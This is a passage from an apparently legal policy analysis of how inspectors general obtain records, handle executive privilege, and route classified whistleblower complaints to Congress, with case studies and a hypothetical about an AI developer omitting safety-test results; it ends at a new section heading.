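An engineer who reports missing results and then loses their job may have two matters open at the same office, one about the results and one about the job, and only the matter about the job has a deadline.

### Records, subpoenas and interviews

Section 406 of title 5 entitles an IG to "timely access to all records" available to the agency that relate to its programs and operations. This right overrides other laws, except those in which Congress expressly mentions the IG and limits the IG's access. For grand jury material, the Attorney General has 15 days to grant or deny a request and may deny it on listed grounds, such as a serious threat to national security.

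An IG's right to obtain records is weaker when another agency holds them. The IG can ask that agency for help, but the agency has to provide it only as far as is practicable and its own statutes and regulations allow. The Defense Department's IG could therefore get a classified assessment of an AI model more easily if the Defense Department had a copy than if only the Department of Energy did.

An IG can subpoena documents and electronic data from a company. If the company refuses, the IG normally needs Justice Department lawyers to ask a federal district court to order compliance. Judges usually enforce the subpoena if the inquiry falls within the IG's authority and the records are reasonably relevant to it. In *Burlington Northern Railroad v. Office of Inspector General* (1993), an appeals court refused because the IG wanted to audit a railroad's tax compliance, which was routine regulation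 and not a check on the agency's own work. An AI developer could cite that ruling against an IG who tried to supervise its safety testing in general, but the ruling would be a weak argument against an IG investigating one misleading report under a defense contract.

The company keeps its attorney-client privilege against an inspector general's subpoena, because the clause that overrides other laws applies to records available to the agency, not to a private firm's legal files.

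Most IGs cannot compel anyone to testify. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *IG Subpoena Authority Act* (2018) recommended a bill to give them that power, but section 406 still lets them subpoena only documents and objects. Since 2009, however, the Defense Department's IG has been able to subpoena witnesses other than federal employees, after giving the Attorney General seven days' notice. It could summon an AI company's chief executive, who could still refuse to answer questions that might incriminate him. For department employees, it relies on their duty to cooperate, and so partly on their superiors to enforce it.

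Section 406 also lets an IG hire outside experts and pay for studies. An office with no AI specialists could pay a laboratory to repeat a disputed test.

### What happens to the findings

An IG can recommend that the department withhold payment or bar a contractor from new work but cannot order either. The agency head must decide on an audit's recommendations within six months and should complete the agreed action within 12 months of the report. If the agency misses the 12-month deadline, the IG must identify the matter in later reports to Congress.

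Congress can learn of an IG's work in several ways:

- The IG reports twice a year to the agency head, who must send the report to Congress within 30 days.
- If the IG finds a particularly serious or flagrant problem, the agency head must forward the IG's report to Congress within seven days. Officials call this a seven-day letter.
- The IG may give a document recommending corrective action to any member of Congress who asks, and must post it online within three days of finalizing it, under section 404.
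- A classified complaint can go to the intelligence committees through the urgent-concern procedure.

None of these lets the IG publish information that another law keeps secret. The IG must report suspected federal crimes directly to the Attorney General. A company named in an audit has 30 days after publication to submit a written response.

### Privilege inside the executive branch

An inspector general (IG) is part of the executive branch, so a department can give its IG a privileged record without waiving the privilege against Congress or the courts. IG staff also routinely handle classified and proprietary records. An IG should therefore have fewer disputes over privilege than a congressional committee.

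The executive branch has two responses to this. The act requires an IG to keep Congress "fully and currently informed" about serious problems, so a president may see disclosure to an IG as a step towards disclosure to Congress. Presidential communications also belong to the president, not to the department that received them. The first response is a better reason to limit what an IG may publish than to refuse access, because an IG can read a record and leave it out of a report. The second is harder to answer because no court has decided whether a department's IG can see such communications over a president's objection.

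For years, ordinary statutes were the more common obstacle. The act's older access clause, which OpenJurist's *5 USC Appendix 6* reproduces, covered "all records" but did not say that it overrode other laws. From 2010, FBI lawyers reviewed records before giving them to the Justice Department's IG and withheld some that they thought other statutes protected.

Other agencies made similar arguments. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, cited attorney-client privilege to withhold documents from the Environmental Protection Agency's IG, who also oversees the board. The IG was investigating whether the board's managers had improperly learned which employees had filed whistleblower complaints. He sent a seven-day letter, and a House committee later held a hearing. In August 2014, 47 IGs wrote to Congress about restrictions on access at the Justice Department, the Peace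 Corps and the board.

In July 2015 the Justice Department's OLC largely agreed with the FBI. It considered three laws that restrict disclosure of wiretaps, grand jury material and consumer credit information, and concluded that the department's IG could see the protected material in many investigations but not all. For example, the IG could get wiretap material for a review of how agents conducted criminal investigations but perhaps not for a routine financial audit. OLC reasoned that Congress had not said clearly enough that "all records" included records these laws protected.

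Congress then made this explicit in the Inspector General Empowerment Act of December 2016, which added the words "notwithstanding any other provision of law" to the access clause. The Act also exempted the Justice Department's IG from the grand jury procedure that applies to other IGs.

The 2016 act removed most statutory grounds for withholding records from an IG. It did not settle claims based on the Constitution, because Congress cannot repeal a constitutional power by passing a law. Lawyers for the White House and the Defense Department relied on that distinction in 2020.

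### The JEDI cloud contract

Under the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, a single company was to supply the Defense Department with cloud computing for up to ten years, at a price of up to $10 billion. The press considered Amazon the front-runner, but Microsoft won the contract in October 2019. President Trump had publicly criticized Amazon and its founder, Jeff Bezos, who owns The Washington Post. Guy Snodgrass, a former speechwriter for Defense Secretary James Mattis, wrote that Trump had phoned Mattis in 2018 and told him to "screw Amazon" out of a chance to bid.

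The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020) examined whether the White House had influenced the contract award. The team had already questioned 18 of its 25 witnesses on this subject, including former Defense Secretary James Mattis, when department lawyers said that his successor, Mark Esper, and Esper's deputy, David Norquist, would not discuss communications with the White House. The lawyers said the president controlled access to his communications within the executive branch, and that the White House did not think the Inspector General Act overrode that power. The IG's office replied that it was part of the executive branch, that giving it the information would not waive any privilege, and that it would not publish privileged material.

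The IG's office eventually let a department lawyer attend the interviews of Esper, Norquist and five other current and former officials. The lawyer opened each interview with a statement claiming the presidential communications privilege. It covered conversations with White House staff, internal department discussions of what the White House had said, and even whether meetings about Amazon and Oracle, another competitor, had taken place. The lawyer then told witnesses not to answer questions such as:

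- whether Mattis had told his staff that Trump wanted Amazon shut out of the contract
- whether Trump had told Esper to review the procurement, which Esper did in the summer of 2019
- what the White House had contributed to that review
- whether a senior military aide had talked about pressure from the White House

The objections sometimes depended on how the team worded a question. An objection kept Esper from saying whether Trump had told him to carry out the review. But when the team asked whether anyone had told him to, he said that nobody had and that the decision was his.

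The IG's office listed the unanswered questions and asked the White House to decide which of them the president would claim privilege over. The first set of questions is dated January 27, 2020, according to an exhibit list in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *JEDI Cloud Procurement Review and Investigative Report*. On February 25 the White House offered written answers, subject to its lawyers' review, but would not say how many questions witnesses could answer. The IG's office declined because it could not have asked follow-up questions, had no assurance that the important questions would be answered, and would have had to release its report much later.

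The report concluded that the office "could not definitively determine the full extent or nature" of the administration's contacts with senior department officials about JEDI. Mattis said he did not recall Trump expressing to him a wish that Amazon not win, but that it could have happened.

The DoD Office of Inspector General could still reach a conclusion about the people who chose Microsoft. It interviewed the chairs of the evaluation teams, the official who made the selection and the contracting officer, and none of them reported pressure for or against a bidder. The White House did not know who most of them were. This is good evidence that nobody pressured the evaluators, but it does not rule out White House influence on Esper's review, which took place during the evaluation.

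The report also found ethical misconduct by two officials. One of them, Deap Ubhi, had refused an interview on his lawyer's advice, so the office relied on documents and other witnesses. The finding against him shows that an IG can prove misconduct without interviewing a central witness when the department has the records.

*New allegations regarding DoD OIG JEDI review* (2021), a memo to Senator Chuck Grassley from his staff, said many whistleblowers had raised concerns about JEDI. It called it odd that the IG had found misconduct by individuals yet judged the contracting process generally sound.

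### The dismissal of US Attorneys

In 2006 the Bush administration dismissed nine US Attorneys. The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the dismissals together with the Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers. The two offices interviewed about 90 people and published their report in September 2008.

They also asked to interview Karl Rove, the president's political adviser, Harriet Miers, the former White House Counsel, and Miers's deputy, William Kelley. All three refused, and the reviewers could not compel them. The White House would not hand over its internal documents. OLC, part of the department under review, had a White House chronology of the dismissals but withheld the full version because the White House objected.

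The reviewers could judge the department's own conduct. They found the process fundamentally flawed and criticized senior officials, including Attorney General Alberto Gonzales, for failing to supervise it. But they could not determine the White House's full role in dismissing David Iglesias, the US Attorney in New Mexico. Republican politicians there had complained about how he handled voter fraud and corruption cases, and dismissing him to influence a prosecution might have been a crime.

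The report recommended that a prosecutor with the power to compel testimony complete the investigation. Attorney General Michael Mukasey appointed Nora Dannehy the same day. In July 2010 the department announced that the evidence did not justify criminal charges. By then Rove and Miers had also testified to the House Judiciary Committee, under an agreement reached after the administration changed in 2009.

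In both reviews, the IG could explain what happened inside the department but not what the White House had contributed. The 2008 report was more useful on this point because it identified who could find that out. An IG who faces the same limit in an AI case could refer the open questions to a prosecutor or describe them precisely enough for a congressional committee to pursue.

### When an agency head can stop an inquiry

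Agency heads supervise their IGs but generally may not stop them from carrying out an audit, investigation or subpoena, according to the text of the act that HUD OIG, the housing department's IG office, publishes. The Defense Secretary is one of the exceptions. Under section 408, he can prohibit an inquiry or subpoena if he decides that this is necessary to preserve national security interests and the inquiry requires access to information about:

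- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence or counterintelligence
- the department's other ongoing criminal investigations related to national security
- anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

The last category could include results from testing whether an AI model can help build a biological weapon. If the secretary uses the power to stop an inquiry, the IG must tell the responsible congressional committees within 30 days, and the secretary must send them his reasons within another 30 days.

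The Director of National Intelligence and the heads of the Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security departments have similar powers over certain sensitive matters. The act gives no such power to the Secretary of Energy, whose laboratories also work on AI.

An agency can also obstruct an IG without using this power. If officials unreasonably refuse to provide information, section 406 requires the IG to report this to the agency head, who may be responsible for the refusal. The IG can then describe the refusal to Congress in a seven-day letter or a regular report.

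### The removals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed 17 IGs, including Robert Storch at the Defense Department. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities." The dismissals included all but two of the cabinet departments' IGs, according to The Independent's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* (2025).

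The Inspector General Act lets a president remove an inspector general for any reason, but he must give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed, case-specific explanation. Trump gave neither, and Storch and seven other fired inspectors general sued in February.

In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that President Trump had violated the Inspector General Act by firing eight inspectors general without the required notice, and called the violation "obvious," according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. She still refused to reinstate them, because Trump could have given the notice and removed them again a month later. She put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for motions for a final judgment,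 which could still bring the former inspectors general back pay, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

The government argued that a president can remove IGs without cause and without waiting 30 days. The argument for this is that the Constitution gives executive power to an elected president. IGs can subpoena companies and refer people for prosecution, and if the president cannot remove them, voters have nobody to hold responsible for how they use those powers. America First Legal, a conservative group that supported the government in court, argued that at-will removal is the default rule and that the Supreme Court's few exceptions do not cover IGs.

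*Slaughter* strengthened that argument. The Supreme Court held that the president must have constitutional authority to remove his "subordinates", but the decision left doubt about which lower-ranking officers Congress can still protect (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, 2026). A district judge soon upheld protections for some of them. In October another judge ruled that the Justice Department had unlawfully dismissed the prosecutor Maurene Comey, rejecting the administration's claim of unrestricted removal power (CBS News, *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*). The judge based that ruling on civil service law, and the case did not concern IGs.

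If removal were unrestricted, the official under review, or that official's superior, could dismiss the reviewer in the middle of an investigation. Thirty days' notice gives Congress time to ask which investigations are open and to request their findings. The president can still choose who serves, so the notice requirement interferes with his power much less than a rule requiring him to show misconduct. But even if the former IGs win on every point, the law would guarantee a future IG only an extra month in office.

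### The Defense Department's inspector general in late 2026

Platte Moring, whom Trump appointed and the Senate confirmed, now runs the office. In September 2026 he and two other IGs published a report on the war with Iran. According to *Inspectors General Live!* (Goldsmith, 2026), the report contained information that the administration had withheld from the public and contradicted the official account of important aspects of the war. Goldsmith, a law professor who once led OLC, concludes that IGs as a group are weaker than before but can still hold the executive branch to account.

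The office had also found that Hegseth sent secret details of air strikes in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app. Trump kept him in his post (Bowman, 2026, *Another shake up at Pentagon as top general is ousted*). An adverse finding has consequences only if the president, Congress or a prosecutor acts on it.

On November 20, 2026, the office announced an audit of how the department awards contracts, loans and investments. The audit will examine controls against improper influence and protections for nonpublic information, in industries including what the memo calls "super intelligence", according to RedState's *The Pentagon Has Flunked Nine Straight Audits* (2026). Democratic lawmakers had requested it after The Washington Post reported on contracts for companies with ties to Trump's sons. The audit could lead auditors to AI developers' files, but it covers how companies won their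 awards, not whether they reported their safety tests honestly.

The memo also says the office has limited resources. An IG's budget request passes through the department and the president before it reaches Congress. If the IG concludes that the amount the president proposes would substantially inhibit the office's work, the president must include the IG's comments in the budget he sends to Congress.

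### What the inspector general could establish in the hypothetical case

The table assumes that the White House provides nothing and that the Defense Secretary does not stop the inquiry.

| Question in the hypothetical case | Evidence available | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the contract or a regulation require the missing results? | The contract and the contracting officer's emails | The IG can answer this from department files |
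| Did the results exist when the developer sent its report? | Raw results and test logs, under subpoena | Yes or no, with dates |
| Who left them out, and why? | Drafts, editing history, company emails, subpoenaed testimony | Who, probably; the reason may depend on privileged legal advice |
| Did department officials know? | Their emails and interviews | Yes or no, except for what they learned from the White House |
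| Did the department rely on the incomplete report? | Payment and approval records | The IG can answer this from department files |
| How serious were the missing results? | The classified assessment, outside experts | An informed estimate |
| Did the White House know about them? | Possibly the company's copy of the chief executive's message | Probably unresolved |

In the hypothetical case, the IG could establish that the omission occurred, when it occurred and probably who was responsible, without any White House record. Those findings would be enough for the IG to recommend that the department demand the results, withhold payment or consider barring the developer from new contracts. If the evidence suggested that the developer had deliberately deceived the department, the IG would also have to refer the matter to the Attorney General.

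The chief executive's message is harder to get, but an IG could still obtain it. The JEDI reviewers sought White House communications from current and former department officials, who followed the department lawyer's instructions. But in the hypothetical case the developer has its own copy of the message, and the IG can subpoena a company. The company cannot itself assert executive privilege, and the duties in Executive Order 14438 concern requests from Congress, not from an IG. The IG would have to show that a message about a release date was relevant to the contract, which would be easier if the message mentioned the tests.

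If the company refused, the Justice Department could decline to enforce the subpoena or ask a court to protect the message as a presidential communication. The IG should subpoena the test results and the message separately, so that a dispute over the message does not delay the results.

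## Taking a classified complaint from an inspector general to Congress

Of the four hypothetical records, the classified agency assessment is the hardest to bring to Congress. An inspector general (IG) can read it, but an engineer who describes its contents in an ordinary letter to a senator risks prosecution. Congress created the urgent-concern procedure for complaints that depend on such material. An urgent concern is a serious complaint about intelligence work, as defined by statute, that an IG can send towards the House and Senate intelligence committees under fixed deadlines.

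The main procedure is in section 3033(k)(5) of title 50 of the U.S. Code. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community reviews the complaint, and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies, forwards it to Congress. Section 416 of title 5 sets out a parallel procedure through the inspectors general of individual departments, including the Defense Department.

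### Who can complain, and about what

The current text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§3033 Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, covers employees of intelligence agencies, people assigned to those agencies and employees of intelligence contractors. It does not require a contractor's employee to work on the intelligence contract. An engineer who tests a developer's commercial models could therefore argue that they qualify if the developer also sells a model to the National Security Agency (NSA). Someone whose employer has no intelligence contract cannot use the procedure.

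Three kinds of matter qualify:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity, if it is a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about public policy
- a false statement to Congress, or a willful withholding from Congress, about a material fact concerning an intelligence activity
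- retaliation, or a threat of it, for reporting an urgent concern

The words "intelligence activity" exclude most complaints about AI safety. A company's decision to sell a model that can help build a biological weapon is not an intelligence activity of the federal government, even though the model may threaten national security.

People rarely use the procedure. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) shows that seven of the 1,177 new contacts with the office's hotline in the six months to March 2026 were urgent-concern submissions.

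### Steps and deadlines

1. The complainant gives the IG a written complaint and confirms that they intend to report it to Congress. If the complainant cannot submit it in writing, the IG must write it down for them.
2. Within 14 days of that confirmation, the IG decides whether the complaint appears credible and sends the decision and the complaint to the DNI.
3. Within seven days of receiving them, the DNI forwards both to the intelligence committees, with any comments.
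4. If the IG does not find the complaint credible, or does not send it on accurately, the complainant may contact the committees directly. The complainant must first notify the DNI through the IG, and must then obtain and follow the DNI's directions on how to make contact securely.

The IG must also tell the complainant about each action within three days.

The two deadlines total 21 days. The text is not entirely clear on whether the DNI must forward a complaint that the IG did not find credible. The IG sends the complaint to the DNI after deciding "whether" it appears credible, which suggests that every complaint goes forward. The direct route in step 4 suggests otherwise, because a complainant would need it less if the committees already had the complaint.

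The table shows what a complainant can do when an official misses a step.

| Missed step | What the complainant can do |
|---|---|
| The IG does not send the complaint to the DNI | Ask the DNI for directions and contact the committees directly |
| The DNI does not forward a complaint that the IG found credible | Tell the committees that the complaint exists; the direct route covers only the IG's decisions and failures |
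| The DNI gives no security directions | Ask again; the statute sets no deadline |
| The IG does not report an action within three days | Complain to the IG or the committees; the statute provides no remedy |

At any stage, the complainant may tell members of the intelligence committees or their staff that they submitted a complaint and the date they submitted it. This right does not cover the complaint's contents.

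A lawsuit would face a serious obstacle because the statute bars courts from reviewing "an action taken" by the DNI or the IG under the procedure. A complainant could argue that a DNI who gives no directions has taken no action. The government could reply that federal administrative law generally treats a failure to act as agency action. In practice, the pressure on a DNI comes from Congress, which can issue subpoenas, delay nominations or cut funding.

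### Who controls classified information

The requirement to obtain the DNI's directions comes from a constitutional dispute that no court has settled. In 1998 the Senate passed a bill to let employees give Congress classified evidence of wrongdoing without their superiors' approval. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) argued in *Whistleblower Protections for Classified Disclosures* (1998) that the bill was unconstitutional. In its view, the president, as commander in chief and head of the executive branch, must be able to decide how and when classified information goes to Congress, and Congress cannot give that decision to his subordinates.

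Congress settled for the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, which sends complaints through an inspector general and an agency head. In the act's findings, Congress nevertheless said that it needs to know about wrongdoing in intelligence agencies, and that no law requires employees to get permission before telling its intelligence committees. When President Clinton signed the act, he stated that it did not limit his power to control the disclosure of classified information to Congress.

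OLC's position draws on *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court said the president's power over access to national security information comes from the Constitution. But *Egan* concerned a worker's security clearance, and the Court left room for Congress to legislate. The executive branch's practical argument is stronger. A single detail can expose a source, and an employee may not know which detail that is. Congress can answer that its intelligence committees routinely handle such secrets, and that officials accused of wrongdoing should not decide whether their overseers hear about it.

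Under the 1998 compromise, the DNI can direct how a complainant contacts the committees but cannot forbid the contact. The DNI can still prevent it by never giving directions.

### The Ukraine complaint

In a July 2019 phone call, President Trump asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to look into Joe Biden, a likely election opponent. An intelligence employee who had heard about the call from colleagues filed a complaint on August 12. Michael Atkinson, then the intelligence community's inspector general, found it credible and urgent and sent it to the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on August 26. Maguire's office asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether he had to forward it to Congress.

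The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) concluded that the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) did not have to forward the complaint to Congress. Its opinion, *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), found that the alleged conduct did not relate to an intelligence activity under the DNI's authority. The president is not a member of the intelligence community, and OLC saw his call with a foreign leader as diplomacy. Inspector General Michael Atkinson had reasoned that the complaint fell within the DNI's responsibilities because they included protecting elections from foreign interference.

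On September 9 Atkinson told the House intelligence committee that an urgent complaint existed, without describing it. On September 25 the White House released its record of the call and let the committees see the complaint.

In October nearly 70 inspectors general asked OLC to withdraw or change its opinion. They argued that OLC had replaced an IG's judgment with its own, and that employees would stop reporting if government lawyers could overrule an IG afterward. OLC did not withdraw the opinion. Its argument about the definition was reasonable, since the definition at the time covered only activities within the DNI's authority. But the inspectors general had the better argument about who should apply it, because a complaint about the president should not need approval from lawyers who work for him.

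The dispute resumed in April 2026, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published documents from Atkinson's review. Tulsi Gabbard, the director, was by then the subject of a complaint under the same procedure. ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used By Congress To Impeach President Trump* (2026) accused Atkinson of interviewing only four people, relying on secondhand information and ignoring OLC's guidance. Under the statute, the inspector general decides only whether a complaint appears credible after a short review, and firsthand knowledge is not required. The White House's own record also confirmed that Trump had made the request.

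### Changes since 2019

Congress responded to OLC's opinion with two laws. In March 2022 it gave IGs sole authority within the executive branch to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern (Congressional Research Service, 2022). In December 2022 it removed the requirements that the reported activity fall under the DNI's authority and involve classified information. Under the statute, OLC can no longer overrule an IG on whether a complaint is an urgent concern, though an IG could still decide that a president's phone call is not an intelligence activity. The IG's new authority also does not make a DNI forward a complaint.

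A third law, in December 2024, made several changes that help complainants:

- Former employees can use the procedure for matters from their time in the job.
- A person who lacks the clearance for certain classified information can disclose it to the IG, if they follow the security procedures for doing so.
- The IG must write down a complaint that the complainant cannot submit in writing.

The same law moved the start of the 14-day period from the day the IG receives the complaint to the day the complainant confirms that they intend to report to Congress. ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* still gives the older rule. A complainant should therefore confirm their intention in writing on the day they file.

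### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

In 2025 an intelligence employee alleged that Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes. The employee also alleged that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department, again for political purposes. The Associated Press reported that the lawyers were Gabbard's, while The New Republic's *Trump Team Locks Down Whistleblower Complaint Against Tulsi Gabbard*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says they worked for the NSA.

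The press reported that the intelligence came from an intercepted conversation in which two foreigners discussed Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law. The Guardian, citing the complainant's lawyer, reported that Gabbard took a paper copy to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and told the NSA not to publish the report. In *Gabbard's office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint*, Nextgov/FCW said it could not verify this reporting. Gabbard's office replied that everything she did was within her legal authority.

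Some accounts say Congress waited eight months to see the complaint and others say nine, because they count from different dates. According to Whistleblower Aid (2026), a nonprofit that represents the complainant, its client filed a one-page complaint in mid-April 2025 and completed it with classified evidence on May 21. The IG's office counts from May 21, which is the better date for measuring the deadlines because the office finished its review exactly 14 days later.

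On that count, the 21 days ended on June 11, 2025. The complaint reached Congress on February 2, 2026, 257 days, or a little over eight months, after filing. In a letter to Gabbard published by Senator Warner's office (2026), Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, put the gap at more than nine months. That would fit the April filing, but their letter dates the complaint to May.

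| Step | Ukraine complaint | Gabbard complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint filed | August 12, 2019 | May 21, 2025 |
| IG's first decision | Day 14: urgent and credible | Day 14: urgent if true, credibility undetermined |
| End of the 21 days | September 2, 2019 | June 11, 2025 |
| Main obstacle | OLC's advice that the complaint was not an urgent concern | No security directions from the DNI |
| Committee leaders learn that the complaint exists | Day 28, from the IG | About day 184, around the time the complainant's lawyers wrote to Gabbard |
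| Members of Congress first read it | Day 44 | Day 257, with heavy redactions |
| Underlying record | White House released its record of the call | Withheld under a claim of executive privilege |

### What the first reviewer found

Tamara Johnson, the acting IG, decided on June 4 that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not determine whether they appeared credible. On June 9, after receiving new evidence, she found that the allegation about restricted distribution did not appear credible, but she still could not assess the one about the unreported crime. Her office closed the complaint that month, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress*.

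Johnson's finding is significant evidence in Gabbard's favor, because Johnson began working in the office under President Biden and Gabbard had not chosen her. But the new evidence is not public, and Whistleblower Aid says the complainant did not learn of the June 9 decision until February 2026. If so, the office missed the three-day deadline for notifying the complainant.

Her successor, Christopher Fox, had been an aide to Gabbard before the Senate confirmed him in October 2025. He wrote that he would probably not have called the complaint urgent, but had to respect Johnson's lawful decision. He also confirmed that the June 9 finding did not affect the complainant's right to approach the committees.

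The complainant had asked for security directions on June 6. Bertrand reports in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* that the IG's office then asked ODNI for them at least monthly. Fox raised the matter with Gabbard in December. She told him she had not known about it and promised to provide the directions as soon as practicable.

### Gabbard's explanation and the objections

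*Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (Klepper, 2026) reports that Gabbard's press secretary denied any delay, though her office also cited the difficulty of reviewing so many classified details, staff changes and the government shutdown as reasons for one. The shutdown began on October 1, 2025, so it cannot explain the period from June to September. The sensitivity of the material is a better explanation. Fox called the underlying report the most sensitive that his office had received in an urgent-concern complaint, and only one earlier complaint, in 2020, had needed hand delivery to Congress.

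ODNI's general counsel blamed the complainant for putting highly classified intelligence in the intake form. The complainant's lawyers replied that the original page contained none, and that investigators had asked for the evidence later. Even if the general counsel was right, the IG's office had been asking ODNI's then acting general counsel for directions since June, so Gabbard's legal office knew about the request, though she may not have.

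Warner told an interviewer that the law gave Gabbard 21 days to send the complaint to Congress, according to The Daily Beast's *Tulsi Gabbard Whistleblower Pleads to Talk About Complaint She Hid*. ODNI's general counsel argued that no deadline applies to security directions. Both can be right because they were describing different steps. If the DNI must forward every complaint, Gabbard missed the deadline by 236 days. If she had to forward only credible ones, she had no fixed deadline, and the complainant could not reach the committees until she chose to answer.

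Fox took the complaint to the Gang of Eight, which consists of the party leaders of both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. They and some of their staff could read it but not keep a copy. ODNI said this satisfied its duty to notify Congress. Whistleblower Aid disagreed, because the statute lets the complainant contact the intelligence committees, which have many more members. Fox explained that the agency that produced the intelligence would ordinarily share it only in oral briefings to the Gang of Eight.

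Members split by party after reading the complaint. Tom Cotton and Rick Crawford, the Republican chairs of the intelligence committees, said it was not credible. Himes said he remained concerned about its contents and the delay.

### The privilege claim over the intelligence report

The Gang of Eight then asked for the intelligence report itself. On February 13 Gabbard's office emailed Democratic staff that it could not provide an unredacted copy, citing "the assertion" of executive privilege over portions of the report. The office did not say in the email who had made the assertion, which is the first question in testing a privilege claim. Warner and Himes called the claim unprecedented for an intelligence report and asked whether the president had asserted the privilege, when and on what basis.

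The two Democrats also argued that the privilege could not apply because Kushner was not a senior official. That argument weakened in August 2026, when OLC concluded that the privilege can cover the president's private advisers. A stronger argument is that a conversation between two foreigners about Kushner is not a communication with the president, whatever Kushner's role. The national security component of executive privilege fits a report of that conversation better, but the committees regularly receive intelligence reports, so the White House would need to explain why this one was different.

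In their February 24 letter, Warner and Himes wrote that they still had not seen the full report and understood that the complainant still had no security directions. Whistleblower Aid had threatened to sue if ODNI did not provide the directions by February 13. Neither dispute had been resolved in the accounts from that month. Himes is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027 and plans to investigate political pressure on intelligence agencies, according to EconoTimes' *House Democrats Plan Probe Into Trump-Era Pressure on U.S. Intelligence Agencies* (2026). As chair he could seek a subpoena for the report, which he could not do in the minority.

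### Jay Clayton's AI role

Jay Clayton took office as DNI on August 3, 2026. On October 4, Trump put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group on AI. It will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

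The urgent-concern procedure covers a complaint only if it concerns a federal intelligence activity, so Clayton's new role does not bring AI safety complaints within it. Meeting AI companies and writing a policy report are not intelligence activities just because the DNI leads them.

The intelligence community's IG can also take ordinary complaints from anyone about activities within the DNI's responsibilities, including activities that endanger public health and safety. An employee of an AI company could argue that the new group's work now falls within those responsibilities. The IG could reply that it does not, because Trump gave Clayton this job in addition to his duties as DNI. Even if the IG accepted such a complaint, the 14-day and seven-day deadlines would not apply.

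The appointment matters more for complaints that do qualify. If a contractor's employee alleged that an intelligence agency had suppressed an assessment of an AI model, Clayton would be responsible for forwarding the complaint or giving security directions. He would also be leading a group that reports to Trump and Wiles and whose stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In September he argued publicly against a pause in AI development. Section 3033 does not provide for anyone else to handle a complaint when the DNI has a conflict of interest, though neither Clayton's role in the group nor his public position shows that he would obstruct one.

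Like the Defense Secretary, Clayton can stop an IG's inquiry on national security grounds. He must then send the intelligence committees his reasons within seven days, and the intelligence community's IG may send the committees comments on those reasons.

### The classified assessment in the hypothetical case

If the NSA wrote the classified assessment in the hypothetical case, and the developer supplies the NSA as well as other parts of the Defense Department, the engineer is an employee of an intelligence contractor and can use the procedure. Whether the complaint is an urgent concern depends on what the engineer alleges.

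| Allegation in the hypothetical case | Likely to be an urgent concern? |
|---|---|
| The developer left test results out of its report to the department | No, unless the report concerned an intelligence program |
| An official suppressed the assessment to avoid embarrassing the White House | Yes; Johnson treated a similar allegation about Gabbard as urgent if true |
| The NSA uses the model in its operations despite a serious flaw that the assessment identified | Probably, if the flaw affects national security |
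| An official told the intelligence committees that the model had passed, knowing that it had failed | Yes, if the result was material to an intelligence activity |
| The government should have used the assessment to delay the model's release | No; this is a difference of opinion about policy |

If the developer has no intelligence contract, the engineer cannot use this procedure. The engineer could still ask the Defense Department's IG for a secure way to report what the assessment contains, and the IG could raise the matter with Congress.

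An engineer who can use the procedure should start with an unclassified page. It can give the agency's name, the nature of the problem and a request for a secure meeting, if those details are not classified. The IG can then obtain the assessment from the agency, which cannot refuse solely because the document is classified. The engineer should not copy the assessment or take it home, because the 2024 protection for disclosures to an IG does not excuse breaking the rules on storing and removing classified documents.

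The engineer should also report the missing test results separately to the Defense Department's IG. If a single complaint covered both the results and the assessment, officials could hold up the unclassified results while they decided who was allowed to read the rest.

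## Whether a privileged disclosure stays protected, and how retaliation is proved

If a developer fires an engineer for reporting missing test results, it may argue that the information was privileged and that the engineer therefore has no claim. That argument usually fails, because most whistleblower statutes do not make protection depend on privilege. Some contain exceptions for secret information, so a whistleblower's lawyer would first check the wording of the statute.

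### "Specifically prohibited by law"

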